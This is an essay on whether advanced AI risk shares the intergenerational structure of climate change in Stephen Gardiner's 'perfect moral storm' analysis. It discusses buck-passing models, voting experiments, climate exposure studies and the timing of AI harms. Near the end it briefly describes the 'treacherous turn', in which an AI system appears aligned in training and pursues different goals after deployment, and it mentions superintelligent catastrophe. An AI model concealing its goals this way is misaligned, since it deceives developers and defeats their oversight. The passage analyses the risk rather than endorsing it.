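# Whether advanced AI risk repeats the intergenerational moral storm of climate change

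## Gardiner's account of climate change as a perfect moral storm

A perfect moral storm is a set of separate obstacles to ethical action that occur together and reinforce one another. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner introduced the term in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006) to explain why people and governments find it so hard to act on climate change, and he published a book under the same title in 2011. By 2026 he had listed artificial intelligence (AI) among other problems that plausibly have the same structure. Whether AI belongs on that list depends on what his analysis requires of a perfect moral storm.

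Gardiner takes the image of a perfect storm from Sebastian Junger's book about the Andrea Gail, a fishing vessel caught at sea by several storms at once, with fatal consequences. Each storm was dangerous alone, and together they were worse. Gardiner's thesis is about how policy gets made, not about which limit on emissions or way of sharing the burden is right. Even if everyone knew the right answers to those questions, he argues, people might still fail to act on them because the situation tempts them not to.

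### Three characteristics, across space and across time

The analysis starts from three characteristics of climate change:

- Dispersion of causes and effects: what someone does in one place or period has effects in others.
- Fragmentation of agency: a vast number of people and institutions cause the problem, and no common structure lets them decide as one.
- Institutional inadequacy: existing institutions cannot get all these agents to do what would be best overall.

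Gardiner calls the spatial form of these three characteristics the global storm. Greenhouse gases affect the climate everywhere, wherever they are emitted, and no world government coordinates the response. Analysts usually model this as a prisoner's dilemma or, since the atmosphere is a shared resource, as a tragedy of the commons. Every country would rather have all countries restrict their pollution than have none do so. But when deciding individually, each prefers not to restrict its own pollution, whatever the others do. If they all act on that preference, no country restricts its pollution, which is worse for all of them than if every country did.

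This model gives some grounds for optimism, because groups often solve commons problems when their members also deal with one another on other matters, as countries do on trade and security. The ecologist Garrett Hardin proposed that the parties agree on sanctions that bind them all, so that no party gains by free riding. A country that understood its own interest would have reason to join such an agreement, but countries lack a global body able to enforce it.

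Other facts about climate change make the deal harder to reach. No country knows exactly how it will fare, so some suspect that they would gain from warming, or at least lose less than their rivals. Existing economies depend on fossil energy, which gives powerful interests a reason to resist change, and the costs of change look more concrete than the harm from inaction. Poorer countries bear less responsibility for emissions but tend to be more vulnerable, and they have little power to hold richer countries to account.

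Gardiner thinks the same characteristics are more serious across time, where they form the intergenerational storm. Carbon dioxide persists long after it is emitted, so warming at any time comes mainly from earlier emissions, and the full effects of present emissions arrive much later, a delay he calls deferral. A society that waits until the damage is obvious will already have committed itself to much more. Deferral also weakens the will to act, because cheap energy benefits people now while the worst harms fall disproportionately on later generations.

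Fragmentation over time may be harder to mend than fragmentation over space. States could in principle unite under one authority. Generations that never coexist cannot do so, and can at best behave as if they were a single agent. Nor can people who do not yet exist punish or reward those who act before them, so the usual remedy of agreed sanctions is unavailable. (Gardiner's formal model, the pure intergenerational problem, takes this to the limit by supposing that generations do not overlap at all.)

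In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* (2017), Gardiner observes that each generation tends to build institutions around its immediate concerns, so that markets and governments with elections every three to five years crowd out concern for later people. He considers three possible causes. A generation might be ruthless, caring only for its own narrow interests; it might be shallow, with a mistaken idea of what is good for it; or its institutions might be oblivious, with no means of registering people's real concern for the future. He thinks obliviousness matters most. If he is right, the storm can arise even among people who care about the future, because their institutions give them no way to act on that concern. He admits that how much concern people have is an empirical matter.

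The two readings differ mainly on whom governments represent. The commons model rests on the assumption, usually unstated, that each government looks after its citizens indefinitely into the future. If that is true, countries that fail to cooperate damage their own long-term interests. Gardiner finds the assumption wildly unrealistic. He thinks governments pursue the narrower concerns of the present. In that case, present people are harming others, and better cooperation among governments would not by itself solve the problem.

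### Weak theories, other species and moral corruption

The 2006 article adds a theoretical storm, by which Gardiner means that even the best moral and political theories deal poorly with the long-term future. They have difficulty with scientific uncertainty, justice between generations, people whose existence depends on present choices, and the moral status of animals and nature. Climate change raises all of these issues at once. His main example of a theory that deals poorly with them is standard neoclassical economics.

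Gardiner's later work adds an ecological storm, which *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2013) lists as a distinct challenge beside the global and intergenerational storms. In this storm, humans as a group hold power over the rest of nature and can pass burdens on to it, a pattern he calls the tyranny of humanity. In *We Never Had Paris*, a critique of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, Gardiner (2026) describes climate change as a global, strongly intergenerational problem that crosses species boundaries and occurs where both theories and institutions are weak.

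Moral corruption is what the meeting of these storms encourages. The term does not refer to bribery. It means distorted reasoning that makes a convenient wrong look acceptable, to others or to oneself. Gardiner names eight strategies, some of which he leaves to their ordinary meaning:

- distraction: turning attention to something else;
- complacency: assuming that the matter is in hand;
- unreasonable doubt: keeping up doubts about the basic science that no evidence could settle;
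- selective attention: dwelling on whatever seems to excuse delay and passing over whatever demands action;
- delusion: believing a comfortable falsehood, for instance that a weak agreement has solved the problem;
- pandering: offering what people want to hear in place of what the problem requires;
- false witness: giving others a misleading account of what has been achieved;
- hypocrisy: professing a concern that one's conduct contradicts.

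Gardiner illustrates pandering with the shadow solution, a policy that seems to address the whole problem but serves the narrow concerns of those who make it. For example, leaders might protect their own constituents for a few decades and present the result as a victory for future generations.

In 2006 Gardiner focused on selective attention and applied the charge to scholars as well as politicians. He suggested that the commons model may owe some of its popularity to its convenience for the present generation, since it moves the discussion to international politics and scientific uncertainty and leaves out the claims of future generations. Gardiner presents this suspicion about motives as a possibility. The model could instead be popular simply because it is familiar and easy to use.

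A more general difficulty with the idea of moral corruption is that both inaction and limited action fit the analysis, since limited action may be a shadow solution. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, his 2026 reply to commentators on the Paris critique, Gardiner maintains that events could have falsified the analysis and did not. Progress large enough, and of the right kind, to protect later generations would count against him. But applying this test requires some prior agreement on what counts as adequate protection, and a critic who thinks present policy is adequate will not accept the diagnosis.

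### The clarifications of 2026

In the same reply, Gardiner answers Matthias Fritsch, one of the commentators, who had asked whether the analysis was meant to explain climate failure completely and why capitalism was not more central to it. Gardiner says the analysis is a necessary and central part of the explanation but not a sufficient one. He agrees that economic structures matter, and he has long used markets as an example of institutions that contribute to the storm. But he declines to tie the storm to capitalism, because the Soviet states had command economies and a poor environmental record, and states own some of the most powerful fossil fuel companies. A revolution could therefore replace the economic system without ending the storm.

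Dan Shahar and David Schmidtz objected that the metaphor of a perfect storm suggests freak bad luck, whereas it is normal for global diplomacy to fail on a hard problem. Gardiner's 2006 definition had described an "unusual" convergence of harmful factors, but he now drops the word as confusing because it can mean either "not routine" or "unlikely". He still holds that climate change is not routine, since institutions that were not designed for such problems fail to handle it, but he does not think it a fluke. Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, had already described the underlying pattern as a "basic standing threat" in human affairs, comparable to the threat that dictatorship poses to liberty. In this pattern, each generation takes modest benefits and leaves severe burdens to later ones. Such a threat will appear in more than one problem, and as early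 as 2014, Gardiner's *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* treated climate change as one manifestation of a wider ethical challenge.

Gardiner's most important clarification for AI is that, in the real world, he is interested in what he calls degenerate cases, which show the basic dynamics "in impure but recognizable ways". Many issues involve none of the storms. Others involve only some of them, involve them to a minor or moderate degree, or combine all of them in a weak convergence. Social security, which he mentioned in 2006 as another intergenerational issue, seems to have the intergenerational problem without much of the global or ecological one. Strong convergence of all the storms has been rare and may be unprecedented, though he expects both strong and impure cases to become more common over the next few centuries.

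### Artificial intelligence as a candidate

Much of the worry about advanced AI starts from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. People can correct this fault in a weak system, but it could be far more dangerous in one that can act on a large scale and resist correction. The extreme outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing most work as well as people do. Timelines matter to any comparison with climate change because they help estimate when the harm would occur. If dangerous systems are ten years away, most people now alive may face them, but if they are a century away, almost everyone at risk has yet to be born.

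Gardiner himself says very little about AI. To show that climate change is not an outlier, he says he has "elsewhere" listed plausible manifestations of the storm, including nuclear proliferation, long-term nuclear waste, intensive agriculture, artificial intelligence, financial deregulation and ocean acidification. He cites no text for the list, and he does not say which risks from AI he has in mind, which storms AI involves or how strongly they converge. Comparable lists in his 2022 essay and in the Paris critique name climate change, nuclear proliferation, nuclear waste, intensive agriculture and "similar issues", but not AI. Gardiner knows the analysis best, but he only suggests that AI fits it, so the case has to be made from the features of AI itself.

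The suggestion could mean several things. The strongest claim is that AI combines all the storms as strongly as climate change does, making it a second full example of something that may so far have happened only once. A weaker claim is that AI shows some of the storms in an impure form, which best fits what Gardiner writes about degenerate cases. The suggestion could also rest on a superficial likeness. Michael Bess of Vanderbilt University groups climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI as four planetary dangers that call for planet-level solutions. That grouping is reasonable by scale, but two dangers can both be global and grave and still differ completely in who benefits, who is harmed and when.

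The looser claim is the interesting one, and it is also the easiest to satisfy too cheaply, because nearly every policy puts some cost on the future. For the likeness to be recognisable in Gardiner's sense, AI should meet most of these conditions:

- Deferred harm. The serious damage arrives well after the decisions that cause it, and falls largely on other people.
- Benefits now. Those who decide, or those they answer to, collect the gains in their own time.
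- Successors who cannot bargain. The people who will bear the cost have no means of rewarding, punishing or making terms with those who impose it.
- Short-sighted institutions. Governments, firms and markets fail to register concern for later people, even where the public has it.
- Tempting excuses. The problem is complex enough for those who gain from delay to justify it, to others and to themselves.

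The global and ecological storms are deliberately left out of these conditions because countries racing to build AI could face an ordinary but dangerous commons problem without any generation exploiting the next. The case for an intergenerational storm depends mainly on deferral. If the harm from AI would fall on the same people who decide to run the risk, they have a selfish reason to prevent it, and those who would suffer it are present to object.

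## Why each generation leaves the cost to the next

The temptation to leave a burden to later people differs from the temptation to free ride on one's contemporaries, and it is harder to remove. Gardiner shows the difference by applying two models to pollution, the prisoner's dilemma and his "pure intergenerational problem", in which generations do not overlap. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent has the two preferences already described for countries. It would rather have everyone restrict pollution than have no one do so (PD1), but it prefers not to restrict its own, whatever the others do (PD2).

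In the pure intergenerational problem, the agents are generations that follow one another in time, and the claims change slightly:

- PIP1: Almost every generation would rather have all generations restrict pollution than have all of them overpollute.
- PIP2: Each generation, when it has the power to decide, prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

Gardiner argues that almost every generation would prefer that all generations restrict pollution, but the first generation is an exception. It inherits no pollution, so under a rule of restraint for everyone it would give up the benefits of polluting and get nothing in return. In a prisoner's dilemma, every party would accept an agreement that bound all of them, but the first generation would refuse one. Gardiner sees a domino effect here, because later generations have no reason to comply if their predecessors did not.

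Every generation faces this problem when its turn comes, not only the first. By then its predecessors have already polluted or refrained, and it cannot change what it inherited. It may wish that all generations, including earlier ones, had shown restraint, but it can choose restraint only from now on, and that benefits only its successors.

The preference for polluting also has a deeper cause than in the prisoner's dilemma, because generations that never coexist cannot restrain one another through sanctions, reciprocity or wider dealings, as people alive at the same time can.

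### The tyranny of the contemporary

In the Paris critique, Gardiner restates the problem as a sequence of groups, G1, G2, G3 and so on, each living in its own period. He makes three simplifying assumptions:

- Nobody belongs to more than one group, so the groups do not overlap.
- Each group cares only about what happens in its own period.
- Each group can affect later groups but not earlier ones.

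He then supposes that each group can take up front-loaded activities, which benefit the group that engages in them and do harm later. He is concerned with those that bring modest benefits to the group and severe harm to those who follow. Under his assumptions, every group will engage in them. He calls this repeated pattern the tyranny of the contemporary, and each instance of it is intergenerational buck-passing.

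The harms also accumulate. Gardiner supposes that each group harms every later group, not just the next one. G2 therefore suffers only from what G1 did, while G4 suffers from what G1, G2 and G3 did. Since the harm from each group is already severe, much later groups could face catastrophe even if no group does more harm than the one before it.

A group in this model need not be a generation in the usual sense. Gardiner says the pattern can occur over various timescales and within governments, corporations and families. A cabinet that postpones a pension reform until after the next election resembles G1, though its members will probably live to see the results. This matters for AI because the successors who inherit a problem might be the next government or a company's next management.

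A generation can also pass the buck by failing to provide benefits. In his 2017 essay on collective responsibility, Gardiner describes back-loaded goods, which burden the generation that provides them and benefit later ones. A selfish generation will provide too few of these, just as it will engage in too many front-loaded activities. He thinks the wrong is clearest when a generation imposes burdens on its successors without their consent and without compensation. Condemning a failure to provide benefits also requires assuming that each generation owes the future at least some investment, an assumption he makes and calls modest.

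His further objection concerns power more than the size of the costs. Later generations are subject to the decisions of earlier ones and cannot hold them to account. Even a generation that happened to treat its successors well would have this power over them.

### A worked example

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that polluting benefits one generation by 1 unit and harms the next by 3, and that restraint neither benefits nor harms anyone.

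| What the generations do | First generation | Each later generation |
|---|---|---|
| All restrain themselves | 0 | 0 |
| All pollute | +1 | −2 |

If all pollute, each later generation gains 1 from its own pollution and loses 3 from its predecessor's, for a total of −2. It would be better off if every generation refrained. But whatever its predecessor did, polluting leaves it 1 better off than refraining. It gets −2 instead of −3 if its predecessor polluted, and +1 instead of 0 if its predecessor refrained.

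The example is milder than Gardiner's 2026 model because each act harms only one later generation. If each act instead lowered every later generation's total by 3, the first four generations would get +1, −2, −5 and −8.

Suppose the polluters now bear a share *s* of the cost of their pollution, instead of none, and the next generation bears the rest. Polluting brings them a benefit of 1 and a cost of 3*s*, so they gain 1 − 3*s*, which is positive only when *s* is below 1/3. If they bear a tenth of the cost, they gain 0.7 and continue. If they bear half, they lose 0.5, and a purely selfish generation would stop.

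The total harm is the same in both cases. Each act of pollution does 3 units of damage for 1 unit of benefit, and if everyone pollutes, each later generation ends up at −2. The share of damage that falls on the polluting generation changes only who bears the harm, but that determines whether a selfish generation has a reason to prevent it. The comparison between climate change and AI depends on how much of the harm from present decisions will fall on the people who make them, or on those they answer to.

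The figure of 1/3 comes from the chosen numbers. In general, if polluting brings a benefit *b* and causes a total harm *c*, a selfish generation gains from polluting only while its share of the harm, *s*, is below *b*/*c*. The greater the harm relative to the benefit, the smaller the share needed to deter that generation. If the harm were a hundred times the benefit, a share slightly above 1 per cent would be enough. Some catastrophes could therefore give present people a strong selfish reason for caution even if most of the victims would live later.

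That conclusion assumes that the polluters expect the harm and take it seriously, since a harm they doubt or ignore will not deter them. It also assumes that they decide collectively, because competing actors within one generation may each keep polluting even when this leaves their whole generation worse off.

Bearing a larger share of the damage may also lead a generation to restrain itself only partly. Suppose a generation can emit up to two units of pollution, and the first is worth 2 to it and the second is worth 1. Each unit does damage of 3, half of which falls on the generation itself. Since each unit harms it by 1.5, it emits the first and forgoes the second. Its emissions fall by half, but the unit it emits still does more harm than good and leaves damage of 1.5 to its successors.

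Gardiner expects governments that serve only the living, or only the older and more powerful among them, to want some cuts in emissions, but probably much smaller ones than later generations need. They would tend to prefer measures that pay off within a few decades, such as adaptation plans, military spending and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). He predicted in 2011 that such governments would become more willing to cut emissions as the threat to the living grew. A fall in emissions is therefore weak evidence that a generation has stopped passing harm on to later ones, because its own share of the harm may have risen.

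### What delay does to those who come after

In the example, the cost of pollution stays fixed, so each generation passes on the same problem it received. In the 2006 article, Gardiner describes three "multiplier effects" that make climate change worse than the example.

Delay means more emissions, which leave later people with more warming to cope with. It also allows more investment in power stations and other infrastructure that burns fossil fuel, which makes changing course later more expensive. When Gardiner wrote, emissions had more than quadrupled since 1950 and were growing by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate they would rise by 22 per cent in ten years and 35 per cent in fifteen.

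Delay strengthens the temptation to pollute when the cost of restraint rises faster than the harm that restraint prevents. If restraint costs the next generation 2 units instead of 1, while pollution still does 3 units of damage, a selfish generation will pollute as long as it bears less than two-thirds of the damage. If the damage doubles as well, the threshold stays at one-third. The cost of restraint can also fall. In the 2017 essay, Gardiner mentions cheaper renewable energy as a reason climate action may benefit the living, but he warns that a strategy based on such savings gives no reason to act if fossil fuels turn out to be cheaper.

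Delay also harms people whom earlier action would have spared. Suppose climate change already threatens generations A, B and C. If A refuses to act, the damage lasts longer and reaches D and E. A has then put new people in danger, as well as failing to help those already in danger. Gardiner notes that under some moral views, this is especially serious because it violates the principle of doing no harm.

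Finally, delay can force tragic choices on successors. If A had acted in time, D might have stayed below some dangerous climate threshold. Past that threshold, D may be so badly off that it has to burn more fossil fuel to protect itself, which harms F. Gardiner thinks this could be permissible as self-defence, in which case A has done wrong by putting decent people in a position where they must harm others. F may later face the same choice and pass the harm on to H. The 2017 essay calls this escalation. Unlike the basic model, it does not require the later generations to be selfish.

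### Generations overlap

Human generations overlap, so the pure model misdescribes the real world. The philosopher David Gauthier, who bases morality on terms that people would accept for mutual advantage, considers this a serious mistake. *Mutual advantage contractarianism and future generations* (1999) quotes his objection that generations do not "march on and off the stage of life in a body". Each person can cooperate for mutual benefit with people both older and younger, and those younger people will later cooperate with people younger still. On this view, a chain of cooperation links the living even to people they will never meet.

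The chain works best when the harm arrives soon. Working adults who will need care in old age have a reason not to ruin the prospects of today's children, who will have to provide it. But if an activity harms only people born a century from now, today's children lose nothing from it. They have some power over their elders, but if they are selfish, they will use it to get something for themselves, perhaps a share of the benefits. They would demand restraint only if they expected their own successors to punish them for not demanding it, and those successors would have to expect the same of the next generation.

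Hauser (2025) reports in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* that Antonio Rangel showed in 2003 that self-interest can sustain such a chain of cooperation between overlapping generations, but only under strong assumptions. In an experiment, Freitas-Groff and colleagues found more limited support for self-interest. Overlap did help, through a combination of altruism, some expectation of reciprocity and other kinds of concern for people.

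Gardiner concedes in a note to the 2006 article that overlap between generations complicates the picture, but denies that it resolves the basic problem. He seems to be right about climate change, since much of the harm will come after everyone now alive has died. In the worked example, overlap raises *s* because some of the people who suffer from a decision were alive when others made it. The size of the increase depends on how long the harm takes to arrive. If the harm arrived within a normal lifetime, overlap could change the problem completely.

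Among people alive today, the harm may fall on the youngest and the benefit on the oldest. In the Paris critique, Gardiner cites a 2021 study by Thiery and colleagues that estimated how many extreme climate events people of different ages would live through. For people over 55 in 2020, the course of warming made little difference. Children under ten could expect about a fourfold increase even if warming stopped at 1.5°C, and children under eight could expect almost a fivefold increase at 3°C. These children are alive while climate policy is being made, but they cannot vote and have little to bargain with. The living as a whole can therefore bear much more of the harm than those in power do.

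### People care about their descendants

Assuming that each group cares only about its own period is also too harsh on most people. Many parents make sacrifices for their children and hope their grandchildren will do well. In the worked example, fairly weak concern for later generations would stop the pollution. A generation that bore none of the cost would refrain if it gave its successors' losses more than a third of the weight it gave its own. If a fifth of the cost fell on the polluters, any weight above a sixth would be enough. Self-interest and concern for others can therefore produce restraint together when neither would alone.

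However, concern for grandchildren does not automatically extend to people several centuries away, and governments may have reasons not to share that concern. Di Paola (2013), in *Climate Change and Moral Corruption*, argues that governments owe most to their living citizens, and businesses to their present shareholders. Governments plausibly have weaker duties to the next couple of generations, but these still fall well short of what Gardiner asks. Di Paola therefore doubts that one can simply condemn these institutions for short-term thinking. He thinks individuals have less of an excuse, since people widely expect personal morality to be impartial, including between the present and the future.

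Di Paola's argument shows that a short horizon can be defended morally, but it does not justify everything a government might do within that horizon. Putting its citizens first when deciding whom to help does not entitle a government to impose severe harm on outsiders for a modest gain, which is what Gardiner's front-loaded activities do to later people. Di Paola's argument has more force against the claim that governments must invest in back-loaded goods for the distant future.

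Di Paola also doubts that better moral reasoning would solve the problem. If short-sighted motives cause the storm, as Gardiner says, then people who see through every bad excuse may still fail to act. Di Paola proposes that individuals commit to practices that build longer-term motives, such as growing food locally, and keep to them whatever others do. This would not be enough if Gardiner is right that the main fault lies in institutions that fail to register concern people already have. Experiments can test whether institutions can fail in this way.

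### The intergenerational goods game

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues reported an experiment in which one group could use up a resource that later groups would need. They put participants into groups of five, called generations, and gave the first a pool of 100 units. Each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled to 100 for the next generation; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five generations on average.

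A fair share was 10 units per person. Anyone who took 10 or fewer counted as a cooperator, and anyone who took more counted as a defector. Leaving units in the pool benefited only other people, so in this sense the game sets *s* to zero.

When each person decided alone, 68 per cent cooperated. Yet of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation, only 4 had refilled. Two were still available to the third generation and none to the fourth. In most groups, a minority of defectors had used up the pool. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total of 60 uses up the pool. If 68 per cent of people cooperate and groups form at random, only about 15 per cent of groups will consist entirely of cooperators.

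The researchers then let other groups vote. Each person proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the group's five proposals. All 20 pools survived every generation. A selfish person would have voted for 20 units, so the rule worked only because most people were willing to leave something for others. Three cooperators could now outvote two defectors. Voting also seems to have reassured people who would cooperate only if others did, since nobody could end up with less than the rest of the group. The proportion of cooperators rose to 88 per cent.

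Hauser and colleagues also made restraint harder by lowering the chance of another generation to 70 and then 60 per cent and, in other games, by lowering the limit on what a group could safely take to 40 and then 30 units. Voting became somewhat less effective, especially with the lower limits, but it still preserved far more pools than individual choice had. It failed in a version where three people followed the median of their own votes while the other two took whatever they liked. Simulations based on the participants' decisions suggested that only 1.5 per cent of pools would last 15 generations under this arrangement, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone.

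Real societies rarely know exactly how much they can safely take. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) studied this uncertainty in a follow-up with 415 people. The limit was 40 units, but they told some participants only that it lay between 30 and 50.

| Share of pools that refilled | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
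|---|---|---|
| Individual decisions | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Median vote | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Uncertainty made no statistically significant difference. Balmford and colleagues also tested whether voting worked only by cancelling extreme choices. In a simulation, they applied the median rule to the amounts people had chosen individually. When participants knew the limit, this raised the share of pools that refilled from 19.1 to 32.8 per cent, compared with 90.3 per cent in simulations based on real votes. Most of the improvement therefore came from people choosing smaller amounts when they voted.

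Both experiments count against the idea that people are generally indifferent to those who come after them. They also support Gardiner's suspicion about institutions, because people who care a lot about their successors can still leave them with nothing. But in the pure intergenerational problem, a united generation chooses to pollute because it is selfish, whereas in the game, most members of a generation want restraint and a few make it impossible.

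Neither experiment can show how much people would give up in real life. In the follow-up, participants could earn a bonus of at most one dollar, and their successors were strangers who would play the same game. Restraint in climate policy costs much more, and many of those who benefit are not yet born. Voting does not always increase cooperation. Balmford and colleagues mention earlier research in which cooperation fell when elected representatives decided for their voters.

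Countries also have no vote that binds them all. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which bound only some countries. Even a vote that bound everyone would include only people alive at the time. The binding vote in the experiments protected later generations because most participants wanted to protect them. A majority that preferred to empty the pool could have voted to do so.

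## When the harms of climate change and of AI fall

How much of a harm falls on the people who cause it depends largely on when it arrives. People call both climate change and AI risk long-term problems, but the phrase covers four features that can occur separately:

- Lag: time passes between an act and its effect.
- Backloading: the effects people feel now come mainly from earlier acts.
- Deferral: the full effects of what people do now arrive much later, largely for others.
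- Irreversibility: nobody can undo the effects, or not soon enough to help those who suffer them.

Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, but the harm from smoking is not deferred in this sense, because smokers bear most of it themselves. Killing the last breeding pair of a species has an irreversible effect with no lag. Backloading requires inherited effects as well as a lag. The first people to burn coal on a large scale set off a slow process, but they inherited hardly any warming.

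The features also cause different problems. A lag makes it harder to see what caused what, and backloading makes present conditions a poor guide to the effects of present behaviour. Deferral weakens the selfish reason to stop the harmful behaviour. Irreversibility prevents people from correcting their mistakes.

### The carbon cycle

Gardiner used nearly the same list for climate change in 2006. Instead of irreversibility he spoke of resilience, by which he meant that the rise in carbon dioxide would be hard to reverse, since nobody had a practical way to remove large quantities of it from the atmosphere. He traced the lag to two causes. Some consequences of warming, such as sea level rise, take a very long time to play out, and carbon dioxide itself stays in the air for a surprisingly long time. On the second point he quoted the climate scientist David Archer, who gave these best-guess estimates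 for carbon from fossil fuels:

| Time from now | Share still in the atmosphere |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 17–33% |
| 10,000 years | 10–15% |
| 100,000 years | 7% |

Archer put the mean lifetime of this carbon dioxide at 30,000 to 35,000 years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, had given a range of 5 to 200 years. The gas leaves the air at very different speeds, which a single average doesn't show. According to *Carbon Dioxide Residence Time in the Atmosphere* (2023), plants, soils and the ocean typically remove half of a given year's human emissions within about 30 years. The ocean keeps absorbing carbon dioxide for another 2 to 20 centuries, after which 20 to 35 per cent is still in the air. Reactions with calcium carbonate remove more over several thousand years, and the remainder lasts far longer.

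A small, long-lived remainder can dominate the average lifetime of carbon dioxide in the air. If a tenth of the gas stayed for 300,000 years and the rest disappeared at once, the mean lifetime would still be 30,000 years. Archer therefore suggested telling the public that carbon dioxide lasts hundreds of years, except for a quarter that lasts essentially forever.

To illustrate backloading, Gardiner noted that by 2000 the world had committed itself to at least 0.5°C of warming, and perhaps more than 1°C, on top of the 0.6°C that scientists had then observed. This needs some correction, because such estimates usually assume that greenhouse gas concentrations stay constant, which would require continued emissions. If net carbon dioxide emissions fell to zero, the ocean and land would keep absorbing the gas and its concentration would fall. Climate scientists now cautiously expect that surface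 warming would then roughly stop.

People alive today therefore have more control over the temperatures they will live through than the 2006 article suggests. But even if they stopped the rise, temperatures would stay high for centuries and the sea would keep rising.

Ice sheets show most clearly that climate harms can be both delayed and irreversible. *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2022) explains that, past a certain point, the melting of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would continue even if global temperatures returned to their pre-industrial level. Nobody knows exactly where that point lies, so one generation could cross it without noticing and leave most of the resulting sea level rise to people born centuries later.

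### Climate harm to people already born

Much of the harm from climate change will nevertheless reach people who are alive now. Most climate research compares periods or levels of warming, which makes it hard to see what any particular generation will go through. In their 2021 study of extreme climate events, Thiery and colleagues followed birth cohorts through their lives instead. They combined 273 projections of heatwaves, droughts, crop failures, river floods, wildfires and tropical cyclones with data on where people live and how long they can expect to live. They then added up the events that an average person would experience. For heatwaves, the global averages were:

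| Warming scenario | Born in 1960 | Born in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to 1.5°C | about 4 | 18 |
| Limited to 2°C | about 4 | 22 |
| Climate pledges as they stood in 2021 | about 4 | 30 |

The estimates for the younger group are uncertain by 7 to 9 heatwaves, but the difference between the columns is much larger. Longer lives explain very little of that difference. Thiery and colleagues attribute 98 per cent of the younger group's increased exposure, across all six kinds of event, to climate change.

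The choice of scenario made a discernible difference only to people who were under 40 in 2020. A cooler scenario would therefore do little to reduce the heatwave exposure of many people who held high office that year, while a newborn would avoid about twelve heatwaves.

In *Global emergence of unprecedented lifetime exposure to climate extremes*, Grant, Vanderkelen and colleagues (2025) asked how many people will live through more climate extremes than they plausibly could have without climate change. For each place, they simulated tens of thousands of lifetimes in a pre-industrial climate by drawing years at random from climate model runs. They called a person's exposure unprecedented if it exceeded the exposure in 99.99% of those simulated lifetimes. They defined a heatwave as a three-day spell of extreme heat that would have occurred in that place about once a century before industrialisation.

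In Brussels, for example, the threshold is six heatwaves in a lifetime. Someone born there in 1960 can expect three, while someone born in 2020 can expect nearly 11 if warming reaches 1.5°C by 2100, 18 if it reaches 2.5°C and 26 if it reaches 3.5°C. In the two warmer cases, the person born in 2020 will pass the threshold at around age 40.

About 16 per cent of people born in 1960 worldwide will face unprecedented exposure to heatwaves, whatever happens to emissions. Of those born in 2020, 52 per cent will face it at 1.5°C of warming and 92 per cent at 3.5°C. Other extremes affect fewer people because they are less widespread. At 3.5°C, 29 per cent of people born in 2020 will face unprecedented exposure to crop failures and 14 per cent to river floods.

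Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2025) published further figures from this research for the 1.69 billion children aged 5 to 18 in 2025. About half of them, 855 million, face unprecedented heatwave exposure at 1.5°C of warming. At 2.7°C, roughly where current policies lead, the number rises to 1,353 million, or 80 per cent.

The harm from climate change depends on poverty as well as age. Grant and colleagues project that, under current policies, 95 per cent of the most deprived fifth of children born in 2020 will face unprecedented exposure to heatwaves, compared with 78 per cent of the least deprived fifth. The poorer group also has less money for protection such as air conditioning.

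Exposure is not the same as harm, however. Grant and colleagues leave out adaptation, which could make the same heat less dangerous. They also count only local events, so their figures exclude smoke from distant wildfires and the effect of failed harvests on food prices elsewhere. Thiery and colleagues omit slow processes such as coastal flooding, which matter most to later generations.

Present policy cannot prevent all the harm to people alive today. *Increasing lifetime exposure to extreme fire weather under climate change in Europe* projects that Portugal, which averaged 14 days of extreme fire weather a year in 1950–1970, will average 25 by 2100 with 1.5°C of warming and 32 with 2.6°C. Eleven of the 18 extra days projected at 2.6°C would therefore come even at 1.5°C.

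None of this research establishes what share of the damage the living will bear, the quantity *s* in the earlier worked example. Grant and colleagues show that a great deal of harm will reach people now alive, but they stop counting in 2113, when they expect the longest-lived national group born in 2020 to have died. The total also includes harm in later centuries, so the living could suffer badly and still bear only a small share of it.

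### Sudden catastrophe from AI

AI could cause several kinds of harm with quite different timing. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) takes actions that suddenly kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks of existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of setbacks that are collectively bad.

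Harm would follow soon after a dangerous AI system acted, though the mistakes behind it could be older. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a possible failure called the treacherous turn, in which a system appears to share its developers' goals during training but reveals different ones after deployment, when it is capable enough to act on them. Such a fault might stay hidden for years while people gave the system more and more responsibility. But no part of this process takes centuries, whereas the melting of an ice sheet does.

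Backloading is also weak. AI is too new for the present generation to have inherited much harm from its predecessors' systems, and a sudden catastrophe could happen without any such buildup. If the people who took the risk were still alive, they would die or lose control along with everyone else, so they could not keep the benefits and leave the harm to their successors. Whether they would still be alive depends on AI timelines.

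An existential catastrophe, on the other hand, would be completely irreversible. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity could not learn from it and install better safeguards afterwards, so all the protection has to come first. The short lag makes this worse, because a sudden catastrophe would leave no time to adapt. The slowness of climate change weakens the motive to act, but it gives people time to build sea walls, develop new crops and move away from the coast.

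### Damage that accumulates

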